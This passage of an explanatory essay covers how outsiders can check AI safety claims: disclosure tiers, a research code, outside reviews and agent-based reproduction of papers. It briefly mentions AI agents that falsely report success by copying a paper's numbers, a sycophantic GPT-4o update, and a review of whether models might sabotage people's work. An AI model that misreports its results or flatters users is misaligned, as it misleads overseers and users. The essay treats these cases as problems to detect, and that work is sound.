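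But the commentary had weaknesses that its own reviewers let through. It argued that if a person started with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, chatted a great deal and finished at 22, which is still a high score, the trial's analysis would link their heavy use with loneliness. But the analysis adjusted for starting scores and would have predicted a final score of about 30 for this person, so a 22 would have counted in the chatbot's favour. The commentary also advised readers to focus on the finding that people were less lonely afterwards, especially with the engaging voice. The overall drop in loneliness has no comparison arm, and the claim about the engaging voice relied on a difference between voice and text that the October version no longer reports.

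Posting early therefore spread a result that didn't hold up, and a peer-reviewed critique corrected only part of it. The preprint also let outsiders see the analysis within days, and the researchers could replace it when they had a better one. But people who read the headlines in March had no reason to look for a new abstract in October.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Readers could at least examine how Fang and colleagues had done their analysis. Many claims about the safety of leading models come with much less detail. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the claims with the biggest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a claim that testers got no dangerous help with weapons from a model may come with a few paragraphs of prose. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index of AI developers'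 transparency, on which the average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has been cited as an example of a comparatively open release. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still can't rerun the tests behind its safety claims.

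Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require more from authors who claim that a leading model is safe enough. The rule would cover papers on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and any paper that tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim and the materials needed to check it. They would also state which model version they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards running, and what remains uncertain. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers.

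| Tier | Who can examine the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, never a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release |

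The last row is the most useful part of the proposal because it gives developers a reason to show their evidence to outsiders. A company could still report that three months of monitoring found no serious incidents, but it couldn't use that claim to justify a release unless an outsider could check the records.

The same tiers would help the invented company, even if it never submits to NeurIPS. It can publish its ordinary prompts and show the ones that mention methods of self-injury only to an outside specialist. For each of the 1,000 prompts, it can publish whether the reply passed with and without the instruction, leaving out the text. Anyone could then confirm that 30 prompts improved and 10 got worse, and recalculate the interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points. They couldn't check whether the scoring was fair, so the specialist would need to do that.

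Navaie goes further, with a code of eight principles for AI safety research that covers sharing materials, reporting failures, matching claims to evidence and having someone independent try to break the result. The code has four levels of disclosure, from fully public to a delayed release, in which researchers publish the reason for secrecy now and the materials later. A committee with at least one outside expert would decide each restriction and set a date for reconsidering it, and its members would sign a public record. The committee is a good safeguard against researchers using danger as an excuse to withhold materials. But a promise to release evidence later doesn't help someone who has to rely on the claim today, so the weaker wording that Vishwarupe and colleagues require should apply until the materials are out.

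In Navaie's pilot, none of ten alignment papers had independent verification (95% interval up to 27.8%). Navaie was the only scorer, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. The measure also put recent papers at a disadvantage, because they can't cite replications that nobody has had time to do, although an outside audit or attack test can take place before publication. The papers did better on honesty about their limits, which nine of the ten discussed in some substance. Four reported worst-case results or attacks, and one met the standard for sharing materials. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two scorers.

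### Secrecy, cost and delay

Some test materials are dangerous to share, such as a set of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a virus, and companies also have trade secrets to protect. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that ethics boards already review patients' records in confidence, and that security teams examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. But reviewers are hard to find, because few people are qualified and many of them have worked with the companies. To protect the panel's independence, the proposal also excludes anyone who has collaborated with the authors in the past five years, which leaves even fewer candidates.

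Most authors would probably need only a few minutes to establish that the rule doesn't apply to them, and the rest might need several hours for the inventory. Outside attack tests and replications take far more work, but Navaie's code doesn't require them for exploratory papers.

A company could also avoid the burden by publishing on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim when a company refuses to show the evidence even in confidence. Their reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's 65 to 80% figure got wide attention from a company post that left out the rates readers needed to check it. A conference can't prevent that, but regulators and journalists could also ask for the inventory.

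Delay is the hardest objection for a team with a deadline. The proposed panel would have five to seven members and review at most five papers per conference cycle in its trial year, so it couldn't help a company that has to decide about a safeguard in three weeks. Such a company could still use the inventory and the scope statement, since it can write both in an afternoon and attach them to its first post.

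### Quick checks by people

A developer in a hurry can invite outsiders to look before publication. The results depend heavily on what it lets them see.

METR has reviewed several developers' accounts of their own risks. In 2025, it examined Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, and largely agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, readers can't see much of the evidence behind METR's separate 11-week study at Anthropic, and METR hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes after the pilot review there.

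Reviewers can also find problems without access to the model, by reading the argument carefully. The outsiders who read Google DeepMind's safety case noticed that its main claim was broader than its evidence. A good critic can do this kind of check even if a company has only two days.

Readers of an outside review need to know how long the reviewers had, what the company withheld, who paid, and whether the company could block publication. A favourable verdict means little if the reviewers saw only a summary. The company should agree in advance to let the reviewers publish their conclusions, including unfavourable ones. Otherwise, readers will end up seeing only favourable reviews.

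### Quick checks by machines

Another check is to repeat a paper's experiment, which AI agents can now attempt. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it set in advance one result supporting the main claim for the agent to repeat, how close the agent had to come, and how much computing it could use. The agent got the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to install the software, fix errors and run the experiment itself.

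| What the authors released | Papers | Share the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The agents are cheap. The largest budget was 96 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The same work would take 12 hours on eight chips and cost $192 at the price the researchers used, plus the cost of running the agent. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

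An agent might also falsely claim success, for instance by copying the number from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace each result back to the run that produced it and give no credit for copied numbers. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on which runs had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. That is good enough for sorting many papers, but a company should have a person confirm any verdict it plans to rely on.

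A successful reproduction is much more informative than a failed one. Suppose 80% of published results are correct, and an agent reproduces 41% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. After a success, the chance that the result is wrong falls from 20% to about 1%. After a failure, it rises only to 29%, because the agent also fails to reproduce 59% of the correct results. A team whose result an agent can't reproduce should investigate why before withdrawing it.

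Rerunning a test also checks only whether the same steps give the same number. An agent that reran OpenAI's live test of the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have found that users liked the update, even though the test measured the wrong thing. Machines can check code and arithmetic, which leaves human reviewers more time to ask whether the outcome measure and the comparison arm make sense.

For safety tests, the first row of the table is the one to aim for. An agent can recalculate the results overnight if the team releases its prompts, judge instructions, model version and scored replies. Without the code, the agent has to guess at details the paper left out, so a failure to reproduce the results is even weaker evidence against the claim.

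### An order for an urgent result

The invented company can combine these routes, using the quick ones first and the slow ones later. Suppose it has about two weeks before it wants to announce its added instruction.

1. **Register the test, on day 1.** The company publishes the claim, the outcome, the number of prompts and the analysis, which takes an hour or two if it has already settled them. It runs the test on days 2 and 3.
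2. **Invite a hostile reader, on days 4 to 8.** This should be someone outside the company who doubts that the instruction works and has no stake in the launch. The company hands over the prompts, replies, scores and code, pays a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and agrees that the reader can publish an opinion. Meanwhile, an AI agent reruns the analysis.
3. **Post the preprint with the data, on day 10.** The company fixes what the reader found and lists any objections it didn't accept, with its reasons. It publishes the prompts it safely can and the pass-or-fail result for every prompt.
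4. **Submit the paper for review, on the same day.** A journal that takes papers all year will usually answer sooner than a conference with one deadline. The company should say in the preprint that review is still under way.
5. **Update the preprint when something changes.** That could be a re-test on a new version, an outsider's correction or the reviewers' comments. Each version should have a date and a sentence at the top saying what is different, with the earlier versions still available.

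The hostile reader's review adds about five days, but users needn't wait for it. The instruction takes few resources and is easy to remove, so the company can switch it on after day 3 and delay only the announcement. If the reader finds a serious fault, the company can switch the instruction off without correcting a public claim.

This separation doesn't work when the claim is the reason for the release, as when a developer says that a model's new safeguards make it safe enough to launch. The outside check then has to come before the launch, and the developer should allow more than five days for it if a failure would be hard to undo. If that is impossible, the developer can release the model to a small group first while the reader finishes the check.

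The journal's reviewers will probably respond after version 2.2 has replaced version 2.1, but their comments can still improve the next test. If they find that the January analysis was wrong, the company should correct the preprint even though nobody uses version 2.1 any more, because other developers may have copied the instruction into their own products.
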